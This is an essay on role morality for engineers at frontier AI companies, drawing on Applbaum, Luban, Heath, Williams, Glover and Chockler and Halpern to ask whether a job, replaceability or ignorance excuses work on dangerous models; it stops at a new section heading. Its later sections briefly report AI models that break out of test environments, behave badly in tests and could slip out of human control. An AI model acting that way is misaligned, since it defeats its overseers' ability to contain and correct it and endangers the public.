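James Liang's lawyer asked for leniency on the grounds that his client had followed orders, not that working for Volkswagen made it right to cheat on emissions tests. An AI engineer whose work is lawful can make the stronger claim that her job permits her to do what would otherwise be wrong. She can compare herself to a prison officer, who may lock a man in a cell although the man's neighbour would commit a crime by doing so.

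Role morality is the view that a job can make it right to do what would otherwise be wrong. It offers a justification rather than an excuse, so it has to meet a harder test. An employee with an excuse only has to explain something about herself, such as that she was frightened or misled, while one who claims a justification has to explain why it was right to do this to the people affected.

### Duties that come with a job

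In "Role Obligations" (1994), the philosopher Michael Hardimon argued that roles create real moral duties. He defined a role obligation as a moral requirement attached to an institutional role, such as citizen, sister or bus driver. The function of the role determines what the duty is, and the duty's force "flows from the role". He rejected what he called the standard view, that people acquire such duties only by signing up for them. Nobody signs up to be a sister, yet most people think that sisters owe each other something. He added that a role creates duties only if people would accept the role on reflection, so a hired killer gets no duties from his trade.

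A. John Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, replies that the standard view is widely held because it is true. In its simplest form, the view is that people have only those institutional duties they freely promised or contracted to perform. Duties that an institution simply imposes on them have no moral force, so holding a role does not in itself bind anyone. If a bus driver ought to keep to the timetable, for example, it is because he agreed to do so.

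*Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles*, a later paper closer to Hardimon's side, argues that people who identify with a role have a weighty reason to do its duties, because doing them gives their lives meaning and lets them be who they have chosen to be. Many researchers who see AI safety as a mission probably identify with their role in this way. But this reason concerns what is good for the researcher, and it does little to justify her work to anyone it might endanger.

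The dispute matters less for AI staff than for sisters, because AI staff agreed to take on their roles. Hardimon and Simmons could agree that an engineer owes her employer honest work. But that obligation doesn't permit her to harm outsiders, which is what the defence needs. Arthur Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, points out that a promise to wrong somebody else has no moral force, whether a contract killer makes it or "a contract liar". The engineer's contract therefore can't justify work that wrongs the public.

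### Dividing the moral labour

Defenders of role morality usually argue that permission to do what would otherwise be wrong comes from the institution the role belongs to. The classic case involves lawyers. In 1973 Robert Garrow, arrested for murdering a camper in upstate New York, told his lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, that he had also killed two missing teenagers. The lawyers went into the woods, confirmed that he was telling the truth, and kept the secret for months while the victims' parents appealed to Armani for information. Most people would despise a neighbour who did that. Armani's defence was that if a client can't speak freely to his lawyer, "you have no real justice system". Hamish Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, is inclined to agree that the lawyers had to stay silent, though he calls it a hard case.

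Armani's defence rests on the idea that people can divide moral work as they divide other work. A defence lawyer can care only about her client because a prosecutor, a judge and a jury are looking after everything else. On Russell's account, a role filters the considerations in a person's decision, removing some and leaving others in place, so it neither replaces ordinary morality nor simply adds one more reason.

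Russell's best example is Linda Keen, who headed Canada's nuclear safety commission. In November 2007 she kept a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, shut because its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-proof emergency generators. Hospitals around the world began to run short of the isotopes it made for scans and cancer treatment. Keen put the chance of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times what international standards tolerate. She said she had no authority to take the isotopes into account. Parliament did, and in December it voted to restart the reactor. Keen objected to the pressure from ministers but not to Parliament's decision. Russell thinks she was right on both points, even if reopening the reactor was the better choice overall.

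Keen could leave the patients out of her decision because Parliament was going to consider them. Russell says he might judge her differently if lawmakers had been unable to act in time. A pretraining engineer who relies on the same division of labour would be leaving out the danger to the public. Inside her company, the people who consider that danger are mainly the chief executive and a few officials who report to him, and they also have a business to run. The engineer has no equivalent of Keen's Parliament to consider what she leaves out.

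Applbaum separates several versions of the division-of-labour argument. The most ambitious is that everyone does better if each person pursues a narrow aim. A conditional version, often used to defend soldiers and lawyers, is that once some people are partisan, it is best for everyone to be, though it might be better still if nobody were. Anthropic's case for competing at the frontier resembles the conditional version because it assumes that rivals will carry on regardless. For either version, Applbaum asks exactly how one-sided conduct leads to a good result. In a criminal trial, someone defending the system can point to the judge and the rules of evidence. It is much harder to say how several companies each trying to win would produce a safe outcome for everyone else.

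### What competition permits

Markets seem to offer an answer, because they turn rivalry into something useful. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), Joseph Heath argues that competition permits conduct that would be wrong elsewhere. A petrol-station owner who cuts his prices to take a rival's customers is doing something he wouldn't like done to him. Both owners end up with lower profits, just as passengers who all leave their newspapers on the train end up with a dirty train. Society encourages the price war anyway because drivers pay less and prices come to reflect how scarce things are.

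On this view, the permission extends only as far as the benefit to outsiders. Heath compares two ways for an athlete to get ahead, training hard and taking steroids. Both force rivals to follow, but hard training produces better sport and mostly improves the rivals' health, while steroids damage them. He also gives an example from Hungary in 1994, where paprika makers improved the colour of their spice by mixing in ground-up old paint that contained lead. Others copied them to keep up, and an epidemic of poisoning followed. Officials had to take all the paprika in the country off the shelves.

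Heath derives several rules for competitors from this:

- They should not profit from market failures, which include shifting costs or dangers onto people outside the deal.
- They should keep to the spirit of regulations as well as the letter.
- They should not lobby against rules that would correct a market failure.
- If a rival plays dirty, they should accept the disadvantage and not copy him.

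Heath admits that competitive pressure would probably stop any company from keeping all of these rules in the near future. He also accepts that pressure from an unscrupulous rival may excuse a manager who breaks them, though it never justifies her doing so.

Heath's argument supports much of what AI staff do. An engineer who makes a model cheaper to run is competing in the way markets are meant to reward. But a company that shortens its safety tests to release a model before a rival is acting more like the paprika makers, because other people bear the danger. Heath calls an arms race the clearest example of a race to the bottom. In later work quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, he wrote that companies that paid the full cost of their production would have no further responsibility to the environment. An AI company can't meet that condition for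 the worst outcomes, since nobody could pay the full cost of a catastrophe that also killed most of its victims' heirs.

Heath wrote mainly about managers, and he remarks that engineers, unlike managers and lawyers, are not preparing for adversarial roles. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* objects that his limits can't apply only to managers, because markets would still go wrong if everyone else exploited market failures. An AI engineer gains little under either view. She has no special permission if Heath's ethic covers only managers, and if it covers everyone in the market, her permission comes with all its limits.

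### The executioner of Paris

Applbaum tested role morality on the case of Charles-Henri Sanson. According to The Paris Review, Sanson was chief executioner to Louis XVI and then to the republic that overthrew him. He guillotined the king and later the members of one defeated faction after another, including some who had recently been giving him instructions.

In *Professional Detachment* (1995), Applbaum constructs a debate between the executioner Sanson and the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26* sets out step by step. Sanson argues that courts pass sentence and he carries it out, and that letting his own opinions interfere would replace the rule of law with arbitrary killing. He thinks it is incoherent to approve of the death penalty but condemn the executioner. He would even kill an innocent person whom a proper court had condemned, because he believes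 people will give up private vengeance only if they trust the state to punish. He says that many citizens would gladly have killed Robespierre, but only he held the office that made the killing an execution.

Mercier answers that the law may require executions, but it doesn't require anyone to become an executioner. He also accuses Sanson of having no integrity, because Sanson kills for whoever is in charge. Sanson replies that he has judged his profession as a whole and found it worthy, and that he would resign if the state became so unstable that executions no longer kept order. That makes him a more serious opponent than Eichmann. He isn't making the cog defence, since in Applbaum's view he knows exactly what he does and, being notorious, has to account for it in public.

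Sanson's remark about Robespierre shows how much his case depends on a choice of words. If "executing" is a different act from "killing", objections to killing don't apply to it. Applbaum rejects this move, which he calls redescription. The new description may be accurate, but the old one remains true, because the executioner still kills someone. He applied the point to lawyers, suggesting that they might be serial liars because they repeatedly try to make others believe things they think false. As he recalls in *Are Lawyers Liars?* (2009), some lawyers protested that he had misdescribed their work. He replies that "zealous advocacy" can correctly describe something that is also deception.

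He illustrates the point with two imaginary countries. In Badland, people cheat, poison and manipulate one another for their own advantage. In Roland, each person appoints somebody else to look after his interests, and these agents do the same things as a professional duty. The people of Roland are proud of their virtue, but their victims are no better off than those in Badland.

An AI engineer might accurately say that she spent her week making a training run more efficient. If Coxon's fears are correct, she also spent it adding to a danger that other people face. The second description doesn't prove that she did wrong, just as "cutting a man open" doesn't prove that a surgeon did. But if it is true, she needs a reason that bears on the danger, and her job title doesn't provide one. Her case is less clear than Sanson's in one respect. Nobody disputed that his work killed people, whereas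 informed people disagree about how much danger hers creates, or whether it creates any.

### Luban's chain of justification

The legal philosopher David Luban worked out what such a reason would have to look like. In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), he argued that a role can justify an act that would otherwise be wrong only if each link in a chain holds:

1. The person's duty requires the act.
2. The role requires the duty.
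3. The institution needs the role.
4. The institution does enough moral good.

Wasserman (1990), in *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?*, recounts Luban's main example. A logistics officer for a famine charity needs trucks from a local boss to get food to a starving village. She overhears him send a man to commit a murder, and he tells her she will get no trucks if she warns the victim. Luban thinks her silence can be justified, because it gets the trucks that carry the food, delivering food is the charity's purpose, and the food will save many innocent lives. If she were working for a team of anthropologists in the same village, she could offer the same kind of justification, but advancing anthropology is not worth a man's life.

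The strength of the last link therefore limits how serious a wrong the chain can justify. Luban thought much of the American system of opposing lawyers had only the modest justification that nobody could easily introduce anything better. *Lawyering for Justice in a Flawed Democracy* (Ellmann, 1990) explains that for Luban this was enough to keep the system but not enough to let lawyers violate ordinary morality in its name. Luban made an exception for most criminal defence, where a lone defendant faces the whole power of the state.

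Wasserman finds a gap in the chain even there. Without the charity worker's silence, the village would have got no food. But if Garrow's lawyers had quietly tipped off the police, criminal defence in America would have carried on much as before. The institution depends on a general *practice* of keeping clients' secrets, and one lapse rarely destroys a practice. So it is hard to see how the great good of the institution can justify one lawyer's silence on one occasion.

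### The chain applied to a pretraining engineer

Suppose a pretraining engineer finds a way to train a noticeably stronger model with the same number of chips. Suppose also that stronger models put the public in greater danger, since otherwise her work would need no justification.

The early links hold easily. Her duty requires her to get more ability out of the chips, and she would hardly be a pretraining engineer without that duty. The links would not hold for everything she might do at work. For example, no genuine duty of her job would require her to leave a bad result out of a safety report.

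Whether the company needs her role depends on what good the company is meant to do. Any company that wants to sell the best model needs pretraining, but Luban's chain has to lead to a moral good. Carlsmith cited several such goods when he joined Anthropic, and pretraining serves them only if the company has to stay near the front to achieve them. That is plausible for research on dangers that appear only in the strongest models, but less plausible for research that would work as well on last year's models.

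Her justification depends mostly on the last link, which holds if a careful company at the frontier really does make everyone safer. If the race is harmful and the company makes it worse, that link fails and the others can't justify her work. She may be an excellent engineer who has done everything her role required, but Sanson could have said as much about his own work.

The strength of this justification depends on how much safer the company's presence makes the public. A company that claims only that its rivals would be somewhat worse has the kind of modest justification that Luban found in civil litigation, which couldn't support exposing the public to a serious danger. A company whose presence greatly reduces the chance of a catastrophe would have a stronger justification, more like the famine charity's. A company might describe itself either way, and nobody has reliably measured which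 description is true of any of them.

Wasserman's gap remains even if every link holds. Without the engineer's improvement, a leading company would most likely stay among the leaders and release its model a little later, so the improvement is not like the trucks. She can fairly answer that the danger she adds is small too, but then she is comparing a small benefit with a small danger, and the company's grand purpose doesn't show which is larger. The answer may depend on timing. An advance that keeps a careful company from dropping out of contention could do good, while the same advance by a company already in the lead may mostly push its rivals to hurry.

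The engineer could also reply that if every engineer at a careful company reasoned like this and held back, the company would fall behind and its good work would stop. That is true, and it is probably the best way to repair Luban's argument. The engineers would then be justifying a shared general policy of building the strongest models they can. But that policy is the company's part in the race, so they can't defend it without defending the company's decision to race. An engineer who makes this argument can no longer claim that the race is only her leaders' business.

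### People who never agreed

Sanson tells Mercier that he kills in the public's name and on its instructions, so if he is to blame, the public is too. An AI engineer can't say this to the people her work may endanger. Rival companies have in some sense agreed to compete and can't complain if they lose, but a farmer who has never used a chatbot hasn't agreed to anything, and he would suffer as much as anyone else if people lost control of AI.

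Most people now know that companies are racing to build more powerful AI, and nearly everyone carries on as usual. Carrying on doesn't amount to agreeing to the race because, as Applbaum points out, expecting something is different from consenting to it. A person buying a used car may expect the dealer to lie about its defects, but that doesn't entitle the dealer to lie.

Still, nobody can require everyone's consent to every risk. Drivers, airlines and power stations all endanger people who never agreed to it, and ordinary life would stop if each of those people had a veto. A public decision by somebody with the authority to make it usually takes the place of consent. Canada's House of Commons voted unanimously to accept the danger at Chalk River for a few months, for the sake of patients. Carlsmith puts the danger from advanced AI at a hundred times Keen's figure or more, for a far worse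 outcome, and Congress has held no comparable vote on it.

The lack of consent limits which benefits can count at the end of Luban's chain, though it doesn't show that the engineer's work is wrong. Profits for investors, or better software for customers, can't justify a serious danger to people who get neither. The benefit has to reach the people exposed, most obviously by making them safer than they would otherwise be. The lack of consent also strengthens Heath's rule about lobbying. If a company says it races only because nobody has made everyone stop, it weakens its own case by opposing laws that might do that.

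### What engineers owe as professionals

*Excuses, excuses (2025)*, a peer-reviewed article from Maastricht University, applies Applbaum's work on roles to AI developers. It argues that developers are central to the business and science of AI but that the industry treats them as marginal to questions of moral responsibility. It says they can be "unthinking" about their own roles while they build machines that are supposed to think. The article also draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that moral agents must answer for more than their roles prescribe and need other people to answer to.

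According to the article, previous studies show that developers feel responsible for more than their role. But they lack a community that would examine their choices, and often a workplace where they could act on their judgement. What people tell researchers is weak evidence of how they behave under a deadline. Still, a developer who accepts that she is responsible for more than her role can't also claim that her role alone determines what she should do.

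Tricia Griffin, who interviewed more than 40 senior developers for her doctorate at Maastricht, says that it suits companies to treat developers as "replaceable cogs" who don't raise awkward questions. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she proposes that legal responsibility should stay with companies or their chief executives, while developers should be morally accountable for their own choices. She regards much of the talk about imminent human-level AI as hype, so her argument doesn't depend on catastrophe. She cites the Dutch child-benefit scandal, in which an algorithm rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. She observes that somebody had set the algorithm's parameters, but the public debate never included the developers.

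Computing already has codes of conduct meant to bind people whoever employs them. Griffin (2024), in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, quotes the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gives computing professionals "a special responsibility to provide objective, credible evaluations and testimony". They should also fully disclose what a system can do and where it falls short. Under the ACM's code, members must report signs of danger and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should keep reassessing those risks or not deploy the system. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) tells its members to put the public's safety, health and welfare first, and to help society understand what new technologies can do and may lead to.

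These codes are themselves a form of role morality, and they make it riskier for an engineer to defend herself by saying "It was my job". She is both an employee and a member of a profession, and her profession gives her duties to the public that her manager can't cancel.

The codes have much less force than those for lawyers, who can lose the right to practise for breaking theirs. The ACM can expel a member, but nobody needs to belong to it to train a model, and an engineer who never joined can say, with Simmons, that she never promised to follow its rules. The codes also don't settle whether she should help build a stronger model. They are much clearer about what she should do if she finds a dangerous flaw and her manager wants to leave it out of the report.

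## If someone else would do the work, does it matter who does it?

An engineer may accept that her profession gives her duties to the public and still see no point in refusing to work on a dangerous model. If she resigned, her company would give the work to someone else and the same model would appear, perhaps a few weeks later. Arendt agreed that bureaucracies treat their officials as expendable, although she thought a court should ignore this. It is harder to ignore outside court, because many people think that acts are wrong when they do harm, and a worker who is easily replaced seems to do none.

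### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example is in *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 book by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. When George says he opposes chemical warfare, the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples who will probably push the research harder.

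Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much well-being they produce overall, should tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would take longer to develop. Williams doubts that this is the right answer. He objects that utilitarianism leaves no room for the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does", as opposed to what other people do. George would develop the weapons himself if he took the job, whereas if he turned it down, he would only fail to stop another man from developing them. Williams connects this idea with integrity, which he suspects utilitarians can hardly make sense of.

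Williams did not think that avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing always comes first. In his other example, an army captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots the other. Williams accepts that Jim perhaps should shoot, and objects mainly to the idea that the answer is obvious.

The argument for George taking the job depends on his being worse at it than the other candidate, so his case is less about replaceability than it looks. An engineer at an AI company who says "better me than someone keener" needs a similar difference, such as insisting on tests that her replacement would skip. If she works as fast and as well as the keener person would have, she can't claim to be holding anything back. She also can't use this defence while claiming that she makes no difference, because the defence depends on the difference she makes.

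### Glover and the bandits

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, started from much the same job in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His scientist admits it would be better if his country did no research on chemical weapons, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover observes that if this excuse works, it is hard to find a crime it wouldn't cover, because there will always be somebody willing to be a hired killer or to run the gas chamber at a concentration camp. Yet he found the excuse difficult to refute. He thought that what matters about an act is its consequences, so he couldn't answer as Williams did, by pointing to whose act it was.

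Glover separates the claim that an act makes hardly any difference from the claim that it makes none. To test the first, he imagines a village where a hundred unarmed people are eating lunch. A hundred hungry, armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's plate. The next week they feel some guilt about doing it again, until one of them realises that each plate holds a hundred beans and nobody would notice losing one. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. They leave with all the food, as before, pleased that none of them has noticeably harmed any villager.

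They have plainly done as much harm as in the first week. Glover concludes that small contributions to a harm count as fractions of it, not as zero, and calls this the principle of divisibility. If a hundred acts together produce a noticeable harm, each act accounts for a hundredth of it. Derek Parfit later devised a crueller version, retold in the New Statesman (2025), in which a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, and all the victims end up in agony.

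The principle applies to work that speeds up a project. Suppose a hundred engineers together finish a dangerous model a hundred days sooner. Each can say that she saved only about a day, but she can't treat her contribution as zero.

Glover didn't apply the principle to cases with what he calls an absolute threshold, such as elections. A candidate either wins or loses, and one more vote for someone who is already far ahead doesn't change the result. The principle is also no answer to the scientist who says that someone else would do the work. He is like a bandit with a hundred-and-first bandit waiting outside to take the same beans, because the villagers would lose their lunch whether or not he took part.

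When a scientist defends taking a weapons job by saying that an equally good scientist would otherwise take it, people often ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this reply fails. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a fair description of what "everyone" is doing has to include the circumstances, so the relevant case is one where every scientist accepts a weapons job that an equally good scientist would otherwise take. In that case, nothing would change.

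He has more hope of answering the scientist by looking at the wider effects of taking the job:

- The scientist could do something useful elsewhere. The person who would take his place may care less about being useful, so the world loses more if the scientist is the one making weapons.
- By accepting the job he makes the work a little more respectable among colleagues who know him. By refusing on principle he makes it a little less so, whereas a disappointed applicant would only complain about the job market.
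- He can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite.
- If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

Glover also describes what he calls spirals. When some people abandon a currency, others lose confidence and abandon it too. Similarly, one resignation may make the next a little more likely, though nobody can predict where such a spiral will begin.

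Williams had considered effects like these and thought them too weak to justify George in refusing the job, since he was "not in a sufficiently public situation" for anyone to follow his example. Glover partly agrees, conceding that for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, the wider effects might favour taking the job. Neither description fits Coxon. He was fairly junior, but he resigned in front of millions of people and won public support from two colleagues. An employee's influence on others therefore depends partly on how she leaves, and she loses most of it if she leaves unnoticed for a quieter job.

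The two men disagree about someone whose refusal really would change nothing. Glover names the opposing view after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Soviet dissident, who said that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by this but suspects they can care too much about their own purity, especially when others suffer for it, as in Jim's case, where refusing would mean nineteen more deaths.

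That criticism has little force against an engineer who resigns from an AI company. If she really is replaceable, her resignation doesn't harm the public, because the company does the same work with someone else. Replaceability can weaken her reason for leaving, but she still needs some other reason to stay, such as a family to support, as George has, or her salary.

### A formula for one person's share

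*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes a way to quantify a person's responsibility for an outcome that others also helped to cause. The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. That test fails when a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. He would still have won if any one voter had abstained, so by this test none of them caused his victory.

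Chockler and Halpern ask how many other things would have to change before a person's act became decisive. If the smallest number of such changes is *k*, then:

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

In the 11 to 0 election, if five of the other voters switched sides, the result would be 6 to 5, and one more switch would make the candidate lose. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote had been 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes would already be decisive, so *k* would be 0 and each of those six voters would have a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser would have a degree of 0 for the result.

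The shares do not have to add up to 1. In the close election they add up to 6, which fits Zimmerman's view that blame is not a fixed quantity for people to divide.

Suppose a project has 100 specialists and will stop if 20 of them leave, because the company can't quickly hire more. Everyone stays and the project continues. One engineer's decision to stay would be decisive only if 19 of her colleagues left, so *k* is 19 and each person who stays has a degree of responsibility of 1/20 for the project's survival. That is five times what she would have if responsibility were divided equally among all 100. If ten colleagues leave, the degree of responsibility of everyone still there rises to 1/10, and if 19 leave, it rises to 1.

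Each specialist's share is smaller when replacements are ready. If the company had thirty equally good people waiting to fill vacancies, fifty people would have to leave or turn the job down before the project stopped, so that share would be 1/50.

That calculation depends on which imaginary situations one is willing to consider, as another of Chockler and Halpern's examples shows. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Chockler and Halpern count Suzy as the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without her, and give Billy no responsibility. If it is reasonable to imagine that Suzy holds back and Billy's accurate throw somehow misses, her degree of responsibility is 1. If that is too far-fetched, one has to imagine that Billy never throws, which counts as one change, and her degree is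 1/2.

An engineer with one replacement waiting is in Suzy's position. She is either fully or half responsible for what she builds, and the formula can't determine which. Having a replacement doesn't reduce her share to zero in either case.

### What she believed, and what the numbers omit

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as her expected degree of responsibility, given what she believed before she acted. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, though none of them knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if each man thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

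Suppose the engineer isn't sure how many resignations would stop her project, and thinks 20 and 5 are equally likely. Her degree of blame for the project's survival is then (1/2 × 1/20) + (1/2 × 1/5), or 1/8. Suppose she also thinks there is a one in ten chance that the finished model will cause a disaster, however many people it takes to stop the project. Nobody is responsible for a disaster that doesn't happen, so her degree of blame for the disaster is a tenth of 1/8, or 1/80. That share isn't negligible, because the disaster could kill a great many people.

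The measure does not capture how wrong it was to take part. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out people's intentions and their alternatives, and they accept that moral judgement needs both. They say that President Truman clearly bears some responsibility for the deaths at Hiroshima, but that judging his decision requires asking what else he could have done.

The formula also ignores duty and fault. One of the 100 specialists may have argued for months that the project should slow down, another may have hidden a bad test result, and a third may have had the job of checking the tests. Each of them has a degree of 1/20 for keeping the project going, but they are not equally to blame.

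Under the formula, people can also reduce their share of responsibility by recruiting accomplices, though Zimmerman thought they couldn't reduce their guilt this way. If two people release the brake of his lorry and both are needed, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If ten people push when two would have been enough, eight would have to stop before the other two became essential, so each person's degree falls to 1/9.

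The figure also doesn't measure what a resignation would achieve. If none of the engineer's colleagues will leave, her departure won't stop the project, although her degree of responsibility for its survival is still 1/20. Kagan (2011) describes the general puzzle this raises for anyone who judges acts by their results. The outcome is bad if enough people do something, yet no single person's act seems to change it. The formula is more useful for showing that the effect of the engineer's choice depends on what her colleagues choose, and she can ask nineteen colleagues what they would do.

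### How replaceable are AI staff?

Frontier AI companies don't treat their best researchers as easy to replace. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million as it assembled a new AI laboratory. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a small number of people in leadership roles could expect such offers. Even so, a company that pays tens of millions of dollars for one researcher presumably either thinks the next candidate would do much worse or wants to keep him from a rival. A researcher with such an offer can't very convincingly say that anyone could do his job.

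Most staff get nothing like that, and a company can usually replace one ordinary engineer. Replacing hundreds at once is much harder, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023. Three days after the board dismissed Altman, employees published a letter threatening to resign unless all the directors stepped down and reinstated him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised jobs to all of them. About 500 of the roughly 770 staff had signed when the letter became public, and more than 700 had signed by the end of the day. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman. A day later the company announced that Altman would return.

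The growth in signatures looks like one of Glover's spirals, since it is much safer to be the six-hundredth person to sign than the first. It also shows how a group can have great power while each member has only a small share of the responsibility. Nobody knows how many signatures it would have taken to move the board. If 400 would have been enough, each of 700 signers had a degree of responsibility of only 1/301 for the outcome.

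But the letter is an imperfect guide to what staff could do about the race. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so it is hard to say how much the letter achieved by itself. The employees also risked little, because Microsoft was offering to let them continue the same work under him. They wanted Altman back, not a more cautious company. Staff who threatened to leave unless their company slowed down would be much less likely to find a rich competitor willing to hire them all on those terms.

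AI has since begun to do much of the work that gave the staff this power. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its production systems, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic judged the quality "roughly at parity" with human work.

Code is only part of research, because someone also has to decide what to build. In September Anthropic published a broader estimate, that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The Chinese news site Ifeng adds, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that the figure was for August and had been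 below 1 per cent in February, and that Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Claude models also did the grading, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact number.

Less independent evidence is available. The evaluation group METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

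If AI agents take over more of the work, a company can lose more people before a project stops. Suppose a project that would once have stopped when 20 of its 100 specialists left can now continue until 60 have left. Each remaining person's share falls from 1/20 to 1/60, and anyone trying to stop the project through a joint refusal has to persuade three times as many colleagues.

This has probably affected junior staff most. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, the company's own study of its workforce, found that it was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as its use of agents grew. According to a summary on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the share fell from 27 per cent of technical hires in early 2025 to 9 per cent in 2026. About a third of the managers in machine learning said they had hired fewer people because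 of AI. Some outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). The company's total staff had nevertheless tripled in a year.

Senior staff may have become harder to replace. By August, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour of human work, and Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before" (The Decoder, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*). A researcher who directs dozens of agents takes more of the company's capacity with her when she leaves than she would have two years earlier.

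So automation lowers each person's degree of responsibility only while a project has more people than it needs. If the company then cuts the team to five supervisors and needs all five, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and none of them can say that someone else would have done the work.

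## How much do staff know, and when is not knowing an excuse?

An engineer who is hard to replace may still say she didn't know her work was dangerous. How good an excuse that is depends on what she didn't know. Hardly anyone at a frontier AI company can now claim never to have heard that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, but many can truthfully say they didn't know that a particular model had behaved badly in a particular test, partly because their employers restrict such information.

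### What staff know about the danger in general

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several other companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They wanted the US government to make sure that slowing down would be an option later, as Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, but they did not ask anyone to stop.

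The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, signed it, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned. akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the first day's list and counted 267 signers who had withheld their names. The named signers included pretraining engineers, a recruiter and several people in sales, so people outside safety teams shared the concern.

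But the signers were a small, self-selected minority. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. The rest may have disagreed, worried about their careers or not seen the statement in time, so we can infer little about what they knew from the fact that they didn't sign.

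A signature also shows only roughly what the signer believes. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably be fatal, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could refer either to models that break out of test environments today or to future systems that wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the drafters left the phrase ambiguous on purpose, and were right to, because it let people with different fears sign the same text. Someone who signed may therefore not expect extinction, but she can hardly say later that losing control of AI had never occurred to her.

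Employees who didn't sign would also struggle to say they didn't know, because an employer's public warning about the product they work on is harder to miss than a petition. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September the two colleagues who publicly supported Coxon were much blunter. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The other colleague, Samuel Marks, leads research there on overseeing AI systems. Writing in a personal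 capacity, he said that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

If Marks is right, the leaders of an AI company could plead ignorance less plausibly than anyone else there. That would make AI companies different from the usual corporate scandal. At Volkswagen, for example, prosecutors and the former chief executive disagreed about whether he had learned what his engineers already knew. Junior staff at AI companies would have a somewhat better excuse than their leaders, especially if Coxon is also right that many executives and senior researchers tone down in the press the fears they express in private.

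But Marks offered no figures, and some employees have the opposite impression. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that several people at frontier companies thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Both accounts may be true, since an executive can think a catastrophe quite likely and still hear less than his engineers about what went wrong in recent tests. Mills's sources were also worried enough to talk to a journalist, so they may be no more typical than the signers of the petition.

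### What companies keep from their own staff

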